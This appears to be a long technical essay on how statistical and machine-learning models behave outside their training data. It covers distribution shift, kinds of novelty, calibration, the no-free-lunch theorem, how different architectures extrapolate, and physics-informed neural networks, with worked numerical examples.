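# Models and AI Advice in Situations Without Precedent

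## What it means for a situation to have no precedent

Statistical models, machine-learning systems and human forecasters all predict by applying patterns from past cases to new ones. This works well when the new case resembles the old ones, but some decisions depend on conditions that no record contains. A city may reach a temperature higher than any in its records. The planet may become four degrees warmer than it was before industrialisation, a state that no weather station has measured. An economy may come to rely on AI systems for most of its research, which no economy has done. People call all three "unprecedented", but the word covers several different conditions, and a model that works in one of them can fail in another.

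A model's *training distribution* is the probability distribution that generated the examples it learned from. The *support* of that distribution is the set of situations that have a non-zero chance of appearing among those examples. Continuous quantities need a more precise definition, because any single exact value has probability zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines a point as belonging to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability. *Interpolation* is prediction inside the support and *extrapolation* is prediction outside it. *Distribution shift* means any difference between the training distribution and the one on which people later use the model.

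A shift need not involve extrapolation. If a hospital's model learned mostly from young patients and the hospital then moves to a town of mostly old ones, the mix of patients changes, but every new patient may still lie inside the support. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the easier problem. Theory can bound the error as long as no situation has become more than a fixed number of times more likely than it was in training. No such number exists outside the support, where a neural network's predictions can be arbitrarily poor unless its designers add knowledge of the domain.

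### Why the geometric test fails

Nobody observes the support directly, so researchers have long used the data alone to test whether the new point lies in the *convex hull* of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. With one variable, the hull is the interval from the lowest value to the highest, and with two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that when data have many variables, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. They start from a 1988 theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier points tends to one if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold is already about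 11 trillion points, and even a thumbnail photograph has thousands of dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, so a new point is nearly always extreme in some direction, even when it comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real images. They checked random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes for each photograph in ImageNet, a large public collection. With 10 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but with 20 features only 26% did, and with 30 only 1%. Networks still classify such images very well, so a test that labels nearly all of them as extrapolation cannot pick out the risky cases. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that although all test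 images lie outside the hull, the extrapolation is limited, which suggests asking how far outside a point lies and in what respect.

A better test measures how densely the training data cover the area around the new case, using features relevant to the outcome. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tried this on more than 700 prediction tasks. In each, they withheld a whole group of materials, such as every compound of one element, and had models predict the energy of the withheld compounds. Most of the tasks were easy. On one database, the best model scored above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, where 1 is a perfect score. The density of training data in the model's internal representation explained much of the difference between easy and hard tasks. When the researchers withheld magnesium, 76% of its compounds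 still fell in well-covered regions, but when they withheld oxygen, 87% fell outside those regions, and the score for those compounds was close to zero.

The density test also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues found only a loose link between density and error for individual materials. They also computed density on a two-dimensional projection of the data, and Balestriero and colleagues had shown that eight other projection methods can make outlying points look interior. More fundamentally, the representation comes from the old data, so it may lack a feature that matters only under new conditions.

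### Four kinds of novelty

Coverage is a matter of degree, and it doesn't show how a case is new. A case can be new in the four ways below, and each requires a forecaster to make different assumptions. Figures without a named source are invented for illustration.

The simplest kind of novelty is a value outside the observed range, which can occur without any distribution shift. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) treat such values as rare draws from the same distribution, inside its support but outside the sample, that are bound to occur in the long run. For most familiar distributions, the chance that a value already above a high threshold u also exceeds x is roughly (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ), where σ sets the scale of the tail and γ its heaviness. Suppose a station has 40 years of readings, with 100 days above 35 °C and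 a maximum of 40.8 °C, and the fit gives σ = 2 and γ = −0.2. A day above 35 °C then has a chance of about 0.0024 of passing 42 °C, or about once in 165 years. With γ = −0.1, which 100 hot days could hardly rule out, it would happen about once in 30 years. Engelke and colleagues stress that regions without data hold no information and that every guarantee there rests on an added assumption, in this case that the tail keeps its shape. They also note that AI weather models handle record-breaking events less well than physical models do. Inputs can also fall outside the observed range. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh (2022) asks whether to trust a clinical recommendation for a patient older than everyone in the training set.

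A case can also consist of familiar parts in a new combination. Say a field yields 2 tonnes untreated, 4 with irrigation alone and 6 with fertiliser alone, and nobody has tried both. Using both would give 8 tonnes if the gains add and 12 if they multiply, and both rules fit the three records exactly. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that prediction for unseen combinations can succeed when the records cover enough of the other combinations and the outcome has a suitably simple product form, of which the multiplying rule is the most basic example. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) use a different method to predict the effects of drug pairs from single-drug data. They assume that random variation between cases acts as if it slightly changed the dose, so the spread of outcomes at one dose gives information about the response curve at other doses.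 The result does not hold if the variation is instead added to the outcome afterwards.

New combinations are easy to overlook because checking one variable at a time misses them. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, modelled where in the world an Australian shrub could live. At 10,785 locations, every climate variable was within the range of the reference data, but at 6,617 of them the combination of variables was unlike the reference data.

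Sometimes the inputs are entirely familiar but their relation to the outcome has changed. For example, Google's flu model, which estimated infections from search queries, was accurate at first but by 2013 overpredicted flu by a factor of two, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. The exact causes remain unknown, though users' search habits had apparently changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives an artificial example in which the probability of a positive outcome for an input of −1 goes from under 1% to over 99%. The inputs follow exactly the same distribution before and after, so inspecting them could not reveal the change.

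Finally, the outcome or a variable that drives it may be absent from every record. Suppose economic growth equals 2% plus b times s, where s is the share of research that AI systems do. In historical data s is effectively zero, so every value of b fits equally well. But at s = 0.8, growth is 2% if b = 0 and 10% if b = 10%. Missing outcomes cause a similar problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists the appearance of a class missing from the training data as one type of shift. A classifier with two labels divides all its probability between them and leaves none for a third. Its designers can reserve some for "something else", but the records do not determine how much.

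### Covariate shift and structural break

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In a *structural break*, a term from econometrics, the relation itself changes. Machine-learning researchers usually call this concept shift, though Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve that name for cases where the inputs keep their old distribution. In 2012, they set aside cases where the inputs and the relation change together as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Many of the situations people call unprecedented are of this kind.

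| Kind of novelty | Type of shift | What more data from the old regime can do |
|---|---|---|
| Value outside the observed range | None if the distribution stays the same; covariate shift if inputs move and the relation holds | Help, if the pattern continues |
| New combination of familiar parts | Covariate shift, if the relation holds | Help, if a known rule links the parts to the whole |
| Familiar inputs, changed relation | Structural break | Estimate the outdated relation more precisely |
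| Outcome or variable that no record contains | Neither term fits well; a model that omits the variable will show a structural break | Very little |

A *regime* here is a period or condition in which one stable set of relations determines outcomes. An *invariance* is a relation that holds across regimes, so it can be learned in one and used to predict outcomes in another.

The condition "if the relation holds" is hard to check. Chen and Xia show that the old distribution places no constraint on the relation at points outside its support, so data from that distribution alone cannot show whether the relation has changed there. Their remedy is to pair new inputs with nearby old ones and compare the outcomes, which requires some outcomes from the new regime. Nobody has outcomes from a future climate, so the claim that the relation is unchanged has to come from theory. *No Epoch Like the Present*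 (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim explicitly. It measures a growing shift in atmospheric data between 1979 and 2025 and argues that conservation of mass, momentum and energy holds in any climate. This argument is strong for the complete physical state but weaker for a model that uses only a handful of variables, because something the model omits may also change.

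Theory and experiment seem at first to disagree about whether more old data would help with inputs outside the training range. The usual theoretical bounds limit the error on new inputs to the error on old ones plus the distance between the two distributions. More old data reduces only the first term, so the bounds guarantee almost nothing for large shifts. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove a stronger result for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. With noise-free data, the error outside the training region also falls towards zero as examples accumulate, out to a distance that depends on how smooth the function is. The solutions of many physical equations are holomorphic.

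Li and colleagues found the opposite with hydrogen. When they enlarged a training set without hydrogen compounds from about 10,000 materials to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes that one very smooth function applies both inside and outside the training region, whereas Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a relation between chemistry and energy that differs drastically for hydrogen. More data from the old regime lets a model learn that regime's pattern more precisely, which helps only as far as the pattern continues. In the field example, a thousand more plots with irrigation alone or fertiliser alone would not change how plausible 8 tonnes and 12 tonnes are.

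### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters often express their doubt as a probability, and there are two common ways to judge these probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will happen. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

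Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the coming summer will include a day above 35 °C. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if such a day occurs and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Over many summers, with a stated probability q and a true frequency p, the average score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Here (q − p)² is the penalty for poor calibration, and p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is. If such days occur in 70% of summers, the forecaster averages 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Calibration alone takes little skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by repeating 70% every year, without distinguishing hot summers from cool ones. Someone who could distinguish them would score closer to zero.

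If the frequency then falls to 30% while the forecaster keeps saying 70%, the average score rises to 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, which is worse than saying 50% every time. The earlier record would have contained no sign of this change. Calibration therefore depends on both the forecaster and the regime. Measuring it also requires many comparable cases, which an event without precedent does not have.

The three cases at the start therefore need different evidence. A heat record in a stable climate is a value outside the observed range, and the shape of the distribution's tail has to carry over. A world four degrees warmer would bring values outside the range together with new combinations of heat, moisture and circulation. Physical law would still hold, but statistical shortcuts fitted to the present climate may not. An economy in which AI does most research could involve all four kinds of novelty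 at once, and nobody has a comparably secure list of what would stay fixed. Judging any model or adviser requires evidence about which kind of novelty is present and what carries over from the old regime to the new one.

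## What models do beyond their data, and what makes them right

A model can produce an answer for almost any input, even one far outside its data, but the data alone cannot show whether that answer is right. Suppose three measurements give y = 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The curve y = x² passes through all of them. So does y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at the three measured points. At x = 4 that term equals 24c, so the prediction there can be any number, depending on c. More measurements between 0 and 2 rule out some of these curves, but others always remain, because the added term can be given another factor that makes it zero at each new point. Adcock and colleagues' theorem narrows the choice only because it assumes that the true curve is holomorphic.

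### Hume, Goodman and the no-free-lunch theorem

David Hume set out the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. This assumption can't be proved by logic, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. It can't be proved from experience either, because anyone who argues that it will hold since it has held so far is already using it. Hume's argument shows that induction has no non-circular proof, but not that induction fails or that all predictions are equally reasonable.

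Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the green pattern continues, emeralds first examined after t will be green, but if the grue pattern continues, they will be blue. The date in grue's definition makes it look artificial only to a speaker who starts with green and blue. A speaker who starts with grue and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, needs a date to define green. So an instruction to "continue the pattern" is incomplete until someone specifies which pattern.

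Goodman considered one of the two predictions more credible because it used terms that people had already used often in successful predictions. That is sensible advice in ordinary life, but it helps less in a new regime, because the record of success comes from the old one.

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, is a mathematical result related to these arguments. If each input in a finite set has one of two labels, and every possible labelling has equal weight, then every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half on inputs it did not see in training. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate a version of the theorem with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule gets all three mornings right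 in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one history. "Same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" therefore do equally well on average.

The theorem applies even to *cross-validation*, the standard way of choosing between models, which holds back part of the data, tests each candidate on it and keeps the best one. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst one, does just as well under equal weights.

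However, equal weights are a very strong assumption, because they make the label of each unseen case a fair coin toss regardless of what came before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object that the theorem assumes a world in which learning is impossible. Wolpert replies that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world, and that showing that the real weights are unequal would still not identify which algorithm does better under them.

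Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no weights: for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. They observe that many real learners take more than data as input. Least-squares regression, for example, also takes a family of curves that the user has chosen, and theory can show that it finds a good curve within that family. This gives a sound reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, but it leaves open whether the family was a good choice, which is the question that matters most outside the data.

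In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove a result about extrapolation that applies even when the true curve is assumed to be smooth, the kind of assumption that weakens no-free-lunch arguments. It requires only two smooth candidate curves that nearly agree over the training range. Let ε be the typical gap between the two curves there, σ the size of the noise and n the number of observations. Any test applied to the data has at most a Φ(√n·ε/2σ) chance of picking the true curve in the less favourable of the two cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is a tenth of the noise, 25 observations allow at most a 60% chance, hardly better than guessing. With 2,500 observations the limit rises above 99%, but it falls back to 60% if the curves are ten times closer together.

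Observations just beyond the old range are far more useful than those within it. One of Aguilar and colleagues' test pairs is x² and 4^(x − 1), which coincide at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between. At x = 3 they give 9 and 16, and at x = 10 they give 100 and about 262,000. One reasonably accurate measurement at x = 3 would show which is right.

### One curve and four predictions

Real learners have an *inductive bias*, the built-in or learned assumptions that decide which pattern they continue, so they do not choose among all possible continuations. Predictions about a falling ball, for example, can depend heavily on this bias. Let x be the time in seconds since someone dropped the ball and y the distance fallen, in units of 4.9 metres. Without air resistance, y = x². Four models learn from measurements between x = 0 and x = 2, where y runs from 0 to 4, and all fit these measurements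 closely. Each then predicts the distance at x = 4.

A *regression tree* splits the inputs into groups and predicts the average training outcome in each group. An input of 4 falls into the last group. If that group runs from 1.9 to 2, the prediction is about 3.8, and if it holds only the final measurement, the prediction is 4. The prediction can never be higher than 4, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Random forests, which average many trees, have the same limit, which became a practical problem for economic forecasters during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) notes that the limit can also be an advantage, since it rules out absurd values.

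A *kernel model* predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With ℓ = 0.5, the similarity between x = 4 and the nearest training point is about 0.0003. The prediction therefore moves back towards the *prior mean*, which is the model's prediction without any data and is usually zero. How quickly this happens depends on ℓ and the assumed noise level, but the prediction at x = 4 will typically be close to 0. A user who set the prior mean to x² would get 16 instead.

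A *ReLU network* is a neural network whose units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. Each unit contributes a function with one kink, so the graph of a network with one input is a chain of straight segments. Beyond the last kink, the graph continues in a straight line. The true curve has height 4 and slope 4 at x = 2, so a network that continues this tangent predicts 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 at x = 4. If its last segment starts at 1.8, the slope is closer to 3.8 and the prediction closer to 11.6.

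The last model fits a quadratic, a + bx + cx². With accurate data, the fit gives a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the model predicts 16.

Now suppose the ball hits the ground at x = 2. The distance then stays at 4, but every measurement up to that moment is the same.

| Model | Prediction at x = 4 | Error if the ball is still falling (y = 16) | Error if it has landed (y = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | at most 4 | at least 12 | 0 if the last group holds only x = 2 |
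| Kernel model, zero prior mean | near 0 | about 16 | about 4 |
| ReLU network | about 12 | about 4 | about 8 |
| Quadratic fit | 16 | 0 | 12 |

The tree is now right and the quadratic is badly wrong. The network would have been right in a third case, in which air resistance stopped the ball from speeding up further after two seconds. A user could choose between these models if they knew how high the ball started, but not from the measurements alone.

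What trained networks do beyond their data also depends on their design. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks to x² between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks with GELU units, a smoothed form of ReLU common in language models, followed the true curve best up to x = 6, but their output eventually became a straight line too. At x = 200, one GELU network gave about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

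More data inside the range does not remove the problem. When Rocha and colleagues increased the training points for a small ReLU network from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell about eightfold, but the number of usable kinks rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved where the kinks sat, and the network's output was still a straight line past the last one.

They also describe an important exception. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, drifted on unfamiliar inputs towards the constant answer that best fits the training data. For the falling ball, that constant would be the average training outcome, about 1.3. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure in some ways more dangerous, because a middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

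### Why ReLU networks become straight lines

A model with several inputs can go beyond its data in many directions. A *ray* is the set of points tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance from the origin. Along a ray, a unit in the first layer computes max(0, at + b), where a and b depend on its weights and on the direction. Once t is large enough, at + b keeps the same sign, so the unit's output is either zero or a straight line. A weighted sum of such units is also a straight line, and the same argument applies to later layers.

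This shows only that the network eventually becomes linear, which could happen very far away. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how fast it happens for two-layer networks in an idealised setting, with infinite width and training in infinitely small steps. Along each ray the slope approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, roughly halving when the distance t doubles. Practical networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training range always scored above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

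Xu and colleagues prove that when the true function is linear, a network that continues in straight lines converges to it everywhere as examples accumulate, provided the training data cover every direction from the origin. This means that a connected part of the support must contain a point in each direction. In the idealised setting, a few well-chosen examples are enough. With two inputs, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) suffice.

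The condition is stricter than the one for ordinary linear regression, which can recover a line from any two points on it. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of a kink, so it needs training data from both sides. Measurements between 0 and 2 cover only the positive direction, so the theorem would not apply to them even if the true relation were y = 2x. In experiments, errors were much larger when the training data left some directions out. Xu and colleagues connect this to missing combinations of features, as when a set of photographs shows camels only in deserts.

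#### Matching the architecture to the task

Many useful tasks are not linear, yet networks sometimes extrapolate well on them. Xu and colleagues explain this with the example of finding the shortest route between towns. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, repeatedly updates the best known distance from the start to each town. For each neighbouring town, it adds the distance to that neighbour and the length of the connecting road, then takes the smallest total. If two neighbours lie 3 and 5 kilometres from the start and the connecting roads are 4 and 1 kilometres long, the totals are 7 and 6, so the new distance is 6 kilometres.

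*Graph neural networks*, which pass information between connected points, have a similar structure. If the designer builds in the step "take the smallest", the learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the learned part can continue correctly to longer roads and larger maps. The more common design sums the information from all neighbours, so the learned part has to imitate "take the smallest" itself. That function is not linear, and the imitation fails outside the training range. In the experiments, only the networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs of unseen size and structure. The choice mattered much less on graphs like the training ones, so an ordinary test would have revealed little of the problem.

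Designers can also put the non-linear step into the inputs. To help a network predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues combined the masses and positions it already had into an input of the form that appears in Newton's law. This added no information, but it left the network only a linear step to learn, and extrapolation improved.

Aguilar and colleagues found an even larger effect with a sine wave. They trained two identical networks on it, one with x as input and the other with sin x and cos x. Both had a training error of 0.3%. On inputs from π to 3π, the first network's error was 156% and the second's was still 0.3%. But on the same inputs, the second network was off by nearly 100% when scored against a ninth-degree polynomial that differs from sin x by about 1% at most between −π and π. The choice of inputs had the same effect on TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular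 data. Its error fell from 226% to 0.1% when the user supplied the sine and cosine inputs, with no change to the model itself.

A model can extrapolate badly even when it has good inputs. Taking logarithms turns y = x² into log y = 2 log x, which is a straight line. A linear regression on the logarithms, trained on x between 1 and 2, predicted values up to x = 10 with an average error of about 3%. A neural network given the same logarithms was off by 83%.

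Rocha and colleagues argue from results like these that a model extrapolates correctly only if its internal form is equivalent to the process that generated the data, and the data also determine the right member of that class. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it is trained on three of them, it will not reproduce the other forty-seven. This condition seems right for exact answers at any distance, but it is too strict for most practical decisions, which need a tolerable error at a particular distance. The GELU network had the wrong form for x² but was still useful some way past its data.

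### Which assumptions justify a prediction

Statisticians have recently tried to work out how far beyond the data a given assumption allows a prediction to extend. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions used for this into three groups: a formula that holds everywhere, a general property such as steady increase or periodicity, and a known mechanism. Their own method belongs to the second group. It assumes that the curve's slope, or some higher derivative, stays within the same range outside the data as inside, and it gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number.

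For the falling ball, the observed slopes run from 0 to 4. If the slope stays in that range, the curve, which is at 4 when x = 2, must lie between 4 + 0 × 2 = 4 and 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 at x = 4. If the ball has landed, the true value is 4, which is just within these bounds. If it is still falling, the true value is 16, which is outside them because the slope keeps rising past 4. We could instead assume the second derivative stays within its observed range. For x² it is always 2, so the upper and lower bounds are both 4 + 4 × 2 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 16. These bounds leave no room for uncertainty, and their prediction is exactly right if the ball is still falling but wrong by 12 if it has landed.

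Pfister and Bühlmann also show that if a single number is necessary, the midpoint of the bounds minimizes the worst possible squared error. Under the slope assumption, the midpoint is 8, which is wrong in both cases. Their method makes the tradeoff in choosing an assumption visible, because a stronger one narrows the bounds but is more likely to be false. The method does not provide a way to decide which assumption to make.

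#### Noise that carries information

Shen and Meinshausen show that random variation can sometimes reveal the curve beyond the data. Most regression models assume that the noise η is added to the output of the true curve g, so that Y = g(X) + η. Their method, *engression*, assumes that the noise is added to the input, so that Y = g(X + η). Šola and colleagues make the same assumption for pairs of drugs.

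Suppose patients respond to a drug according to g(x) = x², where x is the amount they absorb. Doses go up to 2, and the amount absorbed differs from the dose by at most 0.5 in either direction. At a dose of 1, the largest response is 2.25. Data from other doses show that 2.25 is the typical response to 1.5 units, so the largest deviation must be 0.5. At a dose of 2, the largest response is 6.25, which must come from patients who absorbed 2.5. So g(2.5) = 6.25, although nobody received a dose of 2.5. If the random variation had been in the response instead of the amount absorbed, the responses at a dose of 2 would have scattered around 4 and provided no information about higher doses.

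Shen and Meinshausen prove that the method recovers g up to the largest observed input plus the largest deviation. The proof requires g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and the noise to be symmetric and to enter as assumed. Predicting the response at x = 4 this way would need deviations as large as 2, so the noise in the data limits how far the method can extrapolate.

Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range and then drifted moderately, while the predictions of ordinary regression networks scattered widely as soon as they left it. The assumption about the noise is only partly testable. If noise enters first, responses should spread out where the curve is steep, but noise that grows with the dose would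 look much the same.

### Three sources of warrant

A correct prediction can be lucky, as the tree's prediction was when the ball landed. A forecaster has *warrant* for an extrapolation when there is a reason, apart from the fit to old data, to expect the model's pattern to continue. The reason can come from a known functional form, an invariant relation or a composition of familiar parts.

A known functional form is the strongest of these when one is available. The quadratic is trustworthy for the falling ball because the law of constant acceleration implies it, and independent evidence supports that law far beyond two seconds. Its good fit between 0 and 2 seconds is a much weaker reason, since the other models fitted too. Some researchers therefore build physical laws into their models. But this law applies only while air resistance is negligible and nothing is in the ball's way. It stops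 applying when the ball hits the ground, and nothing in the earlier measurements shows that this will happen.

Pfister and Bühlmann illustrate an invariant relation with the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to plan a rocket launch. They contrast this with applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants. Because nobody fully understands the mechanism in that case, nobody knows what stays the same.

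Evidence that a relation is invariant usually comes from several different past regimes. A relation that has survived many changes is a better candidate to survive the next one, but it may hold only over the range where people have checked it. Dropping balls in a hundred towns would show that they fall the same way everywhere for the first two seconds, but not how far they fall in four. It also matters which part of the relation is invariant. On the Moon, a ball falls about 3.2 metres in two seconds instead of 19.6, so a model that had memorised distances on Earth would fail. Distance still grows with the square of time there, so one lunar measurement is enough to predict a fall of about 13 metres in four seconds.

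Composition applies when a new case consists of familiar parts joined by a known rule. The shortest-route network can handle a map larger than any it has seen because it already performs each step correctly. Similarly, the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" applies to any family, including one that appears in no record. Rocha and colleagues point out that some models store a separate set of learned numbers for each person, so they have none for a stranger and cannot apply the rule. Other designs keep the rule separate from the individuals, and one has applied learned rules to new items almost perfectly, though only on narrow tasks.

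The rule for combining the parts needs its own evidence. In the field example, knowing the separate effects of irrigation and fertiliser exactly was not enough to predict the yield from using both. Small errors in the parts can also build up. A model that overshoots by 1% at each step will do well when tested on single steps, but if each step multiplies the result of the one before, the result after 100 steps will be about 2.7 times the correct value.

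## Building physical law into a model

In the falling-ball example, the quadratic model was right at x = 4 because its formula matched the law of motion. Most physical systems have no such simple formula. Engineers usually know a *differential equation*, which relates a quantity to its own rate of change, and have to solve it case by case. Researchers have tried several ways of putting these equations into neural networks, hoping that the predictions will hold where there are no data.

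### How a physics-informed neural network works

The equation u' = −u, where u' is the rate at which u changes over time, describes anything that shrinks in proportion to how much is left, such as the charge in a leaking capacitor. If u(0) = 1, the exact solution is u = e^(−t), which is about 0.0067 at t = 5. But suppose we know only the equation and the starting value.

A *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, takes a time t and returns a number N(t). The curve N is a candidate solution, which is wrong at first because the network's weights start out random. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with up to three parts.

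The *data loss* is the average squared gap between N(t) and any measurements of u. A second part covers the initial and boundary conditions, which here is (N(0) − 1)². For heat in a metal rod, it would also include the temperatures at the two ends. The third part is the average squared *residual* over a set of times the designer picks, called *collocation points*. The residual, r(t) = N'(t) + N(t), is zero wherever the candidate satisfies the equation. Software can compute N' exactly from the network's weights, so it can evaluate the residual at any time without a measurement.

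The total loss is a weighted sum of the three parts, and the weights can matter a great deal. For example, the curve N = 0 has zero residual everywhere, and without measurements only the initial condition rules it out. If the weight on that condition is tiny, this curve has a low loss and training may end near it.

Now suppose all the collocation points lie between t = 0 and t = 1, and a user asks for the value at t = 5. The true solution has zero loss. So does a curve that follows the true solution up to t = 1, where its height is 0.368 and its slope −0.368, and then continues in a straight line, because the loss includes the equation only at the collocation points. At t = 5 this second curve gives 0.368 − 4 × 0.368 = −1.10, a negative amount of charge left. Beyond the collocation points, a PINN's units determine how its curve continues, just as ReLU networks continue in straight lines.

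The remedy is to add collocation points between 1 and 5, which requires no new measurements. The straight line now has a high loss because its residual at t = 5 is −1.47. If the initial condition holds exactly and the residual never exceeds 0.001 in size, the error at t = 5 cannot exceed 0.001 either, so the prediction must lie between 0.0057 and 0.0077. The network is now solving the equation on the new interval, as an ordinary numerical solver would, rather than extrapolating from old data, and its answer is as reliable as the equation is there.

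*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called NOVA. For each new case, NOVA freezes all but the last layer of a trained network and computes the last-layer weights that best satisfy that case's equation and conditions. In one test, the training data were chemical reactions that started from random patterns, and the new cases started from regular geometric shapes. NOVA's typical error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of two purely data-driven networks rose by orders of magnitude. The correct answers came from a numerical solver for the same equation, so the test shows that NOVA can solve the equation in new cases but not that the equation would describe a real reaction there.

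### What happens where the equation is not enforced

In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) made an early systematic study of how PINNs perform outside the range they were trained on. They trained networks on four equations for times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. All four networks had almost no error inside the training range, but immediately beyond it their error began to grow exponentially with time.

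The error stayed small for a diffusion equation, which describes how heat spreads, and for a diffusion-reaction equation, where the prediction at time 1 nearly matched the true solution. It became much larger for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which waves steepen into sharp fronts, and for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate. Once a network fitted the training range, adding layers, neurons or collocation points, training for longer, or using a different type of unit did not improve its extrapolation.

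Earlier researchers had suspected that fine detail in the solution caused the poor extrapolation. Fesser and colleagues tested this with the *Fourier spectrum*, which describes a curve as a sum of waves and lists the strength of each. They built a solution from twenty waves that all fade at the same rate, some as short as those in the Allen–Cahn solution. The network extrapolated it almost perfectly. On Burgers' equation, networks designed to capture short waves did no better than ordinary ones.

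A change in the relative strengths of the waves did predict failure. In the two easy equations, a fixed pattern fades and the proportions stay the same. In Burgers' equation, a smooth wave steepens, so describing it takes more and more short waves, and the networks failed to reproduce this shift. Success on the easy equations is therefore weak evidence that a PINN has learned the equation. A fixed shape that shrinks by e^(−t) is about the simplest pattern to continue, and a network could do so without having learned anything about diffusion.

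Fesser and colleagues also tried *transfer learning*, in which a network trains on related problems first. They trained a network on Burgers' equation with three values of viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer for a fourth value. This cut the extrapolation error by an average of 82%. However, the first round of training had enforced the equation at times up to 1, so the network had already learned from similar solutions in the test range. When the first round covered times only up to 0.5, the reduction was 51%. Both versions fitted the training range worse than a network trained from scratch.

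### Models trained on many equations

A PINN normally solves one case. A *neural operator* learns from many solved cases and maps the description of a new one, such as its starting state and viscosity, directly to a solution. A *physics foundation model* is a larger network trained on simulations of many systems. Its designers hope to reuse it for systems it was not trained on.

*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) makes an optimistic case for this approach. Its model handled boundary conditions that were absent from training and outperformed other foundation models on long predictions. However, its initial error was considerably higher on entirely new physics than on familiar systems.

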